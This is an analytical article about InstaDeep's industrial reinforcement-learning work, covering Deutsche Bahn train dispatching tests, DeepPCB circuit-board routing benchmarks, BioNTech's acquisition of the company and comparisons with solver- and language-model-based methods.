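That earlier program represents an existing timetable as a graph. Each node is an event, such as a train reaching a platform or a set of points, and each link gives the minimum time between two events. After a disruption, a neural network chooses which trains to reroute or reorder, and a mathematical model then calculates the new times and speeds. This is much closer to the combination of RL and operations research that Beguir had promised.

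Deutsche Bahn and InstaDeep tested this program on seven disrupted timetables for the same Magdeburg network, each covering two hours. They compared it with a first-come-first-served rule and the solver Gurobi, which could run for up to an hour per timetable. They trained one version of the program on the same timetable it would later repair, and tested the other on timetables it had not been trained on. The figures are average delays per train in seconds.

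| Trains | First come, first served | Gurobi | Network, familiar timetable | Network, new timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 721 | 127 | 2 | 61 |
| 20 | 1,685 | 24 | 4 | 140 |
| 25 | 481 | 85 | 11 | 45 |
| 25 | 1,482 | 109 | 10 | 1,037 |
| 30 | 541 | 43 | 130 | 619 |
| 35 | 3,459 | 88 | 25 | 998 |
| 35 | 4,174 | 379 | 96 | 427 |

The last column matters most, because a dispatcher can't train a network for three days after a tree falls. On new timetables, the network beat Gurobi twice and lost five times, and its average delay over the seven cases was about four times Gurobi's (475 seconds against 122). The researchers called the quality similar in most cases, which is hard to defend when the delays are 998 and 88 seconds. They also wrote that the network always beat first come, first served, but in the 30-train case it did slightly worse.

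On familiar timetables, the network beat Gurobi in six of seven cases, so either Gurobi stopped before finding the best plan or its model left out some changes the network could make. The result suggests that the network can represent very good plans but struggles to generalize to new situations.

The network was clearly faster. It needed about 10 to 20 seconds regardless of the number of trains, while Gurobi used its full hour with 35 trains. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) states that classical methods need over an hour for 35 trains, apparently based on this result, but the hour was only the time limit the researchers had set. A fair test for dispatching would compare the two plans after 20 or 30 seconds.

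### The assistant that dispatchers already use

ADA-PMB, a dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn's DB InfraGO, gives the Gurobi solver one minute to look for the plan with the least total delay at passenger and freight stops, taking train priorities into account. The plan typically covers the next 20 minutes. If Gurobi finds a plan with 100 minutes of delay and proves that no plan can have less than 92, the gap is 8%. ADA-PMB passes on recommendations only if the gap is at most 10%.

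Zieger and Richta list six areas where the assistant was active in 2025, with 500 to 2,200 train runs a day. The busiest area averages about 30 runs per 20 minutes. The Magdeburg tests involved a similar number of runs, but over longer periods. The claim that solvers are too slow for dispatching is therefore wrong for areas of this size.

Zieger and Richta acknowledge that solvers scale poorly, as Beguir argues. DB InfraGO therefore divides the network into areas and passes results from one to the next. The combined plan may not be the best for the whole network. The CTMS is meant to remove that limitation, but the published Magdeburg tests also cover only one area.

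ADA-PMB also uses machine learning. A program trained on earlier traffic situations suggests speed profiles to Gurobi, which doesn't have to use them. Richta (2025), who heads the team behind the assistant, reports in slides on the pilots that these hints improve performance by up to about 10%. Hints about the order of trains didn't improve it significantly, so the team doesn't use them.

The first pilot began in 2020 on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. Another pilot followed in 2022 between Frankfurt and Hanau, where fast, slow and freight trains share tracks. Around Frankfurt, dispatchers accepted 7,183 recommendations (about 70%) on which train should go first where lines merge, and rejected 3,048. The trains' relative position, Deutsche Bahn's measure of time gained or lost, was on average 100 seconds better when dispatchers followed the advice than when they chose another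 order.

This is evidence from real trains, which the CTMS lacks, but it doesn't come from a controlled trial. Dispatchers may have rejected advice mostly in difficult situations, where delays would have been longer anyway. The effect also varied widely between locations and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

KI Dispo, Deutsche Bahn's RL tool for dispatching, is meant for dispatchers at the companies that run trains and can show them the effects of a decision up to an hour ahead. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), Deutsche Bahn's slides for the German Data Science Days, describes intensive test phases with these dispatchers but gives figures on effects only for ADA-PMB. A year later, Zieger and Richta described RL at DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, as still being tested.

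Zieger and Richta also prefer a solver because DB InfraGO is legally required to treat Deutsche Bahn's trains and those of its competitors equally. If a freight company complains that its train had to wait, DB InfraGO can use the solver's bound to show how close the plan was to the best one under the stated priorities. It is hard to explain why a neural network put one train ahead of another, so they conclude that such methods "seem not feasible" for an infrastructure manager.

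This conclusion is awkward for the CTMS, which the same subsidiary is developing, but it may not rule the system out. A solver could compute a bound for the network's plan afterwards, or use the plan as a hint and improve it. But the CTMS will need a way to justify its decisions, and Schneider and colleagues don't discuss one.

Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the assistant now covers four corridor regions, including Frankfurt and Munich–Lindau. It remains advisory. DB InfraGO plans to build it into dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027, which would replace the phone calls to signallers.

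### Learned and planned trains in Flatland

The Magdeburg simulator belongs to Deutsche Bahn, so outsiders can't easily check the results. Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move across a grid, lets anyone compare methods on the same task. The winner of its 2020 competition, a team called An_Old_Driver, used planning algorithms and no RL. Its program planned trains one at a time, each avoiding those already planned. It then repeatedly removed part of the plan and looked for a better replacement. When a train broke down, the others kept to the planned order at each crossing, which prevented deadlocks.

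RL has improved since then, but Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, including Adrian Egli of the Swiss Federal Railways, write in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) that existing RL methods often do worse than operations research and struggle on dense rail networks. They think one cause is that a single neural network has to learn both when a train should depart and where it should go. Departures are rare in the training data, but a badly timed one can jam the whole rail network.

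Their program uses one network for departures and another for routes. Both learn by imitating good moves found by a Monte Carlo tree search. With 80 trains on a small map, about half reached their destinations and no more than 5% deadlocked, while most of the rest never set off. That was the best result of any method they tested, including An_Old_Driver's. With only seven or ten trains, An_Old_Driver's method got the most trains to their destinations.

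The comparison at high density slightly favours the new program. Castagna and colleagues gave every train the same speed, so about 64 of the 80 trains were moving at once, compared with 46 under the competition's mixed speeds, for which An_Old_Driver had designed its method. The figure of one half also can't be compared with Magdeburg's 94%, because the Flatland map was far more crowded.

Castagna and colleagues criticise the Magdeburg program for depending on its simulator and a fixed track layout. The fixed layout matters less to a railway than to a researcher, since the tracks around Magdeburg seldom change, but it means nobody has yet shown that a network trained there could run trains around Cologne. In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) argue that neither solvers nor RL is sufficient on its own. Solvers are effective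 but need a view of the whole system and a lot of expert design.

### Stuttgart first

In March 2025, Deutsche Bahn cut back its digital programme. It halted a project to replace fixed track sections with moving blocks, which would let trains run closer together, and scaled down its plans for driverless trains. It kept the CTMS for the Stuttgart rail hub, as heise online reported in *Internal recordings reveal*. The cuts still affect the CTMS, because Deutsche Bahn designed it to use moving blocks, and without them even a perfect optimizer has less capacity available.

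Digitale Schiene Deutschland plans the first operational use for 2029, on the main line of the Stuttgart S-Bahn. The trains there will drive themselves with a driver on board, so the CTMS can send them exact speeds. A suburban line is also an easier place to start than a network such as Magdeburg's, where freight trains and expresses share the track.

The latest official account is the German government's *Aktueller Stand der Umsetzung des europäischen Systems für das Management* (2026), a reply on 12 June to questions from members of parliament. Citing Deutsche Bahn, it called the CTMS a working prototype that can plan train runs and reschedule them after simulated disruptions. Nearly seven years after InstaDeep won the tender, the system was still not controlling real trains. Deutsche Bahn is to develop it into a production system "in the coming years".

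InstaDeep's current role is unclear. The 2022 partnership could run until the end of 2029, and Deutsche Bahn has not announced an early end to it, but neither the government's reply nor Digitale Schiene Deutschland's 2025 summary of the Magdeburg results mentions InstaDeep. If the Stuttgart schedule holds, the CTMS will first control passenger trains in 2029, the last year the partnership could run.

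## Taxis, containers, circuit boards and the move to biology

Outside its railway work, InstaDeep has applied its methods to taxis, containers, airports and circuit boards. Detailed figures are available only for the circuit-board product, and most of them come from the company itself.

### Taxis in New York

Beguir and Laterre opened their 2019 talk with a live demonstration of taxi routing in New York. The program had to serve thousands of ride requests with hundreds of taxis, predict demand and answer within 30 seconds. They report that it planned routes in under 10 seconds and improved efficiency by more than 3%.

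The slides don't identify the client or the baseline, or define efficiency. If efficiency means distance driven, a 3% gain would save 3,000 kilometres a day for a fleet that drives 100,000. That gain would be impressive over a good optimizer but modest over the rule "send the nearest free taxi".

The speed is also hard to judge. Classical algorithms take well under a second to match 300 free taxis to 300 waiting passengers with the least total driving. The problem gets much harder when passengers share cars, or when a taxi should head for a place where requests are likely soon. Learning could help there, because demand follows patterns such as rush hours. The slides don't show how much of the 3% came from predicting demand.

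### Car makers, containers and an airport

The notes to Intel's 2019 podcast mention work on ride-sharing and vehicle routing for "large car companies" and on container loading for supply-chain customers, but name no customers and give no results. The only measurements relevant to container loading come from the Ranked Reward puzzles, which left out weight distribution, one of the constraints Beguir and Laterre list for real packing.

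According to the same notes, Beguir said that RL can model, simulate and solve a problem without any data from the customer. That is plausible for containers, since engineers can generate random boxes and calculate which ones fit, but less so for ride-sharing, where the program needs to practise on realistic requests. The taxi demonstration used data from New York.

In 2024, TechCrunch reported that InstaDeep was also working with Fraport, the operator of Frankfurt Airport, to optimize airport operations. The article doesn't say which operations or whether they improved.

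### How DeepPCB learns to route a circuit board

A printed circuit board holds electronic components and connects them with thin copper lines called traces. Two traces on the same layer can't cross, so most boards have several layers, and a trace moves between them through a small metal-lined hole called a via. Vias add cost and can disturb signals. DeepPCB, which InstaDeep launched in 2019, draws the traces automatically and can also place the components.

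Routing is a sequential decision problem because each trace takes up space that later traces may need. The shortest path for one connection might fill the only gap between two chips, so the next connection has to take a long detour or can't get through.

DeepPCB's *What Reinforcement Learning Actually Learns When Routing a PCB* explains how routing a circuit board becomes an RL problem. The state includes the existing traces, the missing connections, the free space and the design rules, such as the minimum distance between traces. An action might extend a trace by one grid step, add a via or remove a trace that is in the way. The reward favours finished connections and penalises long traces, vias and broken rules.

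Suppose the program earns 10 points for a finished connection, and loses 0.1 points for each millimetre of trace and 1 point for each via. A 30 mm trace on one layer scores 10 − 3 = 7, while a 12 mm trace with two vias scores 10 − 1.2 − 2 = 6.8, so the program learns to prefer the long trace. If the deduction for a via is only 0.5, the short trace scores 7.8 and the program learns to prefer it instead. The engineers set the priorities through these numbers, and the program may exploit anything they forget to include. DeepPCB's developers warn that a surprising layout can indicate such a loophole.

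The program trains in simulation, making millions of attempts on thousands of real and artificial boards. It starts with random moves and no hand-written routing patterns. Circuit boards are easier to simulate than railways, because most design rules concern distances that a computer can check exactly. Electrical interference, heat and mechanical stress are harder to model, and the developers acknowledge that the network may not capture them.

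The first version seems to have learned each board separately. PCD&F's *InstaDeep Releases DeepPCB AI PCB Routing Platform* explains that users could watch the routing improve as the system learned to solve their board, with results in 24 hours. Some readers of Hackaday's *DeepPCB Routes Your KiCad PCBs* (2019) joked that the wait meant people were doing the work. Learning each board from scratch also loses the benefit of training once for many decisions. The current engine is trained in advance, so it can reuse what it has learned.

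It is less clear whether DeepPCB learns from its customers' boards. DeepPCB's page for large companies promises that the engine doesn't learn from uploaded files, which protects confidential designs. But in *KiCad Autorouter Alternative*, a post on the product's blog, Cohen refers to patterns the engine has learned across 27,721 boards uploaded by users of the design program KiCad. If the promise holds, a firm benefits from InstaDeep's training of the engine, but its earlier boards don't improve the results for later ones.

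### What DeepPCB can handle

The early version could route up to 150 pairs of pins on two layers. DeepPCB's *PCB Autorouter Benchmark 2026* covers more than 32,000 routing jobs up to April 2026. In one of them, the engine completed a board with 5,208 connections on eight layers in about 14 hours. The median job took 4.6 minutes and made every connection. One job in ten took more than two and a half hours.

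| Connections | Layers | Boards with at least 95% of connections made |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 2 | 90.6% |
| 51–100 | 2 | 89.5% |
| 1–50 | 4 | 82.6% |
| 51–100 | 4 | 90.4% |
| 101–200 | 4 | 88.2% |
| 201–500 | 4 | 72.0% |
| 51–100 | 8 | 100% |
| 101–200 | 8 | 83.3% |

These are real boards from paying and trial users, so they are the best evidence that one of InstaDeep's industrial RL products works in practice. But 95% is a generous threshold. On a board with 400 connections, it leaves up to 20 for an engineer to finish, often in the most crowded places. The benchmark also counts only jobs that produced a result, checks only basic design rules, and doesn't compare DeepPCB with any other router.

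Cohen makes a stronger claim for KiCad boards, that 95.6% of them reached the 95% threshold. But about three quarters of those boards have four layers, and no four-layer group in the table exceeds 90.4%. In the benchmark, 95.6% is the average share of connections made across all boards, so Cohen may have confused that average with the share of boards that reached the threshold.

Engineers still do part of the routing. In the examples in DeepPCB's *Frontier AI PCB Design*, they routed the critical connections by hand and then let the engine do the rest. The company estimates that routing a six-layer board with 212 connections manually would take 56 hours and that DeepPCB saves about 38 of them. The engine ran for less than two hours, so most of the remaining 18 hours would presumably be human work.

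The public version of the KiCad plugin, released in May 2026, accepts up to 1,200 connections. Cohen writes that it can't yet match the lengths of traces for modern DDR4 and DDR5 memory, whose signals have to arrive together. It also doesn't place components, though DeepPCB's web platform does.

### Tests against other routers

One user in the forum thread for EEVblog's *DeepPCB AI AutoRouting TESTED!* (2023) reported giving the same board and constraints to DeepPCB and to Freerouting, a free program that uses conventional algorithms. DeepPCB stopped after about two hours with 77 vias and some connections still missing. Freerouting finished the board in 10 minutes with 49 vias.

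The test covered a single board, and DeepPCB has changed a lot since 2023. Another user in the same thread pointed out that the conventional router in Altium, a professional design program, had also failed on the board in EEVblog's video. But the test contradicts a simple version of Beguir's argument, that a learned program beats hand-written rules because it learns. A third user had seen Altium's router match trace lengths for memory chips well, which DeepPCB's plugin still couldn't do three years later.

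Other comments in the thread make DeepPCB's reliance on engineers look less like a weakness. One experienced user advised against ever letting an automatic router do a whole board, and routed power supplies by hand before starting Freerouting. Several others said that placing components took them longer than routing or mattered more.

InstaDeep has published a newer comparison with Quilter, a rival AI product, on three open-source boards. DeepPCB made 97.3% of the connections on average, against 87.7% for Quilter. InstaDeep claims DeepPCB used 44% fewer vias, but its own counts add up to 355 for DeepPCB and 456 for Quilter, which is 22% fewer. Anyone can download the boards and repeat the test. Because Quilter also uses AI, the comparison doesn't show that learning beats the best conventional routers.

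DeepPCB's *Bringing AI and Cloud to PCB Routing* compares the product with its own past performance. On a two-layer test board with 444 connections, the number of vias fell by more than half in a year, with the same computing budget and model size. The method is clearly improving, but an old version of DeepPCB is a weak baseline if Freerouting could beat it. Song, Park and colleagues (July 2026) wrote in *PCBWorld*, a test environment for automated board design, that learning-based methods "still lag behind rule-based routers". That statement is about the field as a whole and is not a measurement of DeepPCB.

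### What BioNTech bought

In January 2023, BioNTech agreed to buy InstaDeep for £362 million in cash and shares, plus up to £200 million if InstaDeep met future targets. ITPro's *BioNTech signs £560m acquisition of UK AI firm InstaDeep* quotes BioNTech's chief executive, Ugur Sahin, who wanted AI in all parts of the company, from drug discovery to manufacturing. The two companies had worked together since 2019.

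Biology became InstaDeep's main task after the purchase. At BioNTech's first AI Day, in October 2024, Beguir said the goal was to become "a leader in digital biology", according to Constellation Research's *BioNtech, InstaDeep bet on genAI models to advance R&D, drug discovery*. He argued that industrial optimization work in biology and in other fields would reinforce each other, because the same technology has many uses. He told TechCrunch much the same when asked why a drug company would let its AI subsidiary work for other industries.

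Most of the models shown that day, however, learn patterns from existing protein or DNA sequences. BioNTech's *Form 6-K* (2024), which contains the slides, presents one model that generates protein sequences and another that analyses DNA much as a language model analyses text. A scientist can fix some properties of an antibody, such as the length of one section, and have the protein model generate sequences to match. RL appears briefly, in two slides on computing that report training 240 times faster and 13 times cheaper than before.

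A year later, Beguir gave RL a more prominent place in his own talk. In his slides in BioNTech's *Form 6-K* (2025), he announces an "Era of Experience", a phrase from the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, in which AI agents learn by doing. The slides list three new RL papers by InstaDeep, one about combinatorial optimization. But they also list six papers in Nature journals, none about RL, and most of the later talks are about genomes, proteins and tissue images. The newest DNA model was trained on the genomes of more than 150,000 species.

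Generative models suit biology because there are huge collections of sequences to learn from, while testing a new protein means making it in a laboratory, which is far too slow for millions of trials. RL suits packing and circuit boards because there are few examples of ideal solutions, but a computer can score an attempt almost at once. InstaDeep's turn to generative models is therefore not evidence that RL failed in industry, though the company's most prominent work no longer tests Beguir's argument about decisions. The AI Days make the shift look somewhat larger than it is, because BioNTech holds them to explain its drug business to investors.

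InstaDeep has continued its industrial work under BioNTech, which lets it operate independently. InstaDeep had about 240 employees at the time of the deal and more than 400 by October 2024. It launched a professional version of DeepPCB that month, and in August 2025 Beguir still described its business to Nenni as "AI-powered decision-making systems for enterprises". The KiCad plugin and the partnership with the pump maker Wilo date from 2026.

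BioNTech is the new source of uncertainty. The company lost about $1.56 billion in the first half of 2026 and plans to leave several manufacturing sites, affecting up to 1,860 jobs, according to PharmaVoice (2026). Sahin and his co-founder Özlem Türeci left the management board on 30 November, according to Bionity's *BioNTech vervollständigt neues Führungsteam*. Guido Oelkers, head of the Swedish drug company Sobi, is to become chief executive by February 2027.

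BioNTech has announced no change to InstaDeep's position, but Alvarado (2026), in *BioNTech taps Sobi executive Oelkers as its next CEO*, describes BioNTech as becoming more of a cancer specialist. A loss-making cancer company has an obvious use for protein models but less reason to pay for circuit-board routing, unless the routing business can support itself.

### Language models that write the rules

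Beguir objects to heuristics mainly because they take work to write. Language models can now do much of that work, as the FrontierCO comparison showed.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, has put this approach to industrial use. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. One of its tasks was to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This resembles packing, except that each job takes up processor time and memory instead of width and height. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits and those processors stay unused.

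AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores how well a job suits a machine. Google uses the formula to recover stranded computing resources that average 0.7% of its worldwide total. The developers chose this approach over deep RL because the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. This result seriously challenges Beguir's position because it comes from the company behind AlphaZero and concerns a large planning problem in daily operation.

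The approach addresses two of Beguir and Laterre's complaints. The system learns from earlier attempts, though it stores the result as code rather than in a neural network. When the constraints change, engineers can edit the code or run the search again. Readable code would also help a railway that has to justify letting one train go first. But the approach needs an automatic test of quality, so it depends on an accurate simulator, as RL does.

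A trained RL policy answers in seconds, which is an advantage over a slow solver but not over a short formula that a computer can evaluate in far less than a second. DeepPCB isn't always fast, because on complex boards it explores hundreds of candidate layouts before choosing one.

A better defence is that some decisions depend on too much detail for a short rule. Whether a trace should go left or right around a chip may depend on dozens of connections that haven't been routed yet, and a network can take all of them into account without anyone writing the pattern down. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage outweighs decades of work on conventional routers.

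The two approaches can also work together. DeepPCB now has an assistant called Cooper that takes plain-language instructions, such as a request to protect the power section, and sets up the board before the trained engine routes it. Companies can connect their own AI agents to the engine, so a language model could select what to route and the RL policy could route the individual traces.
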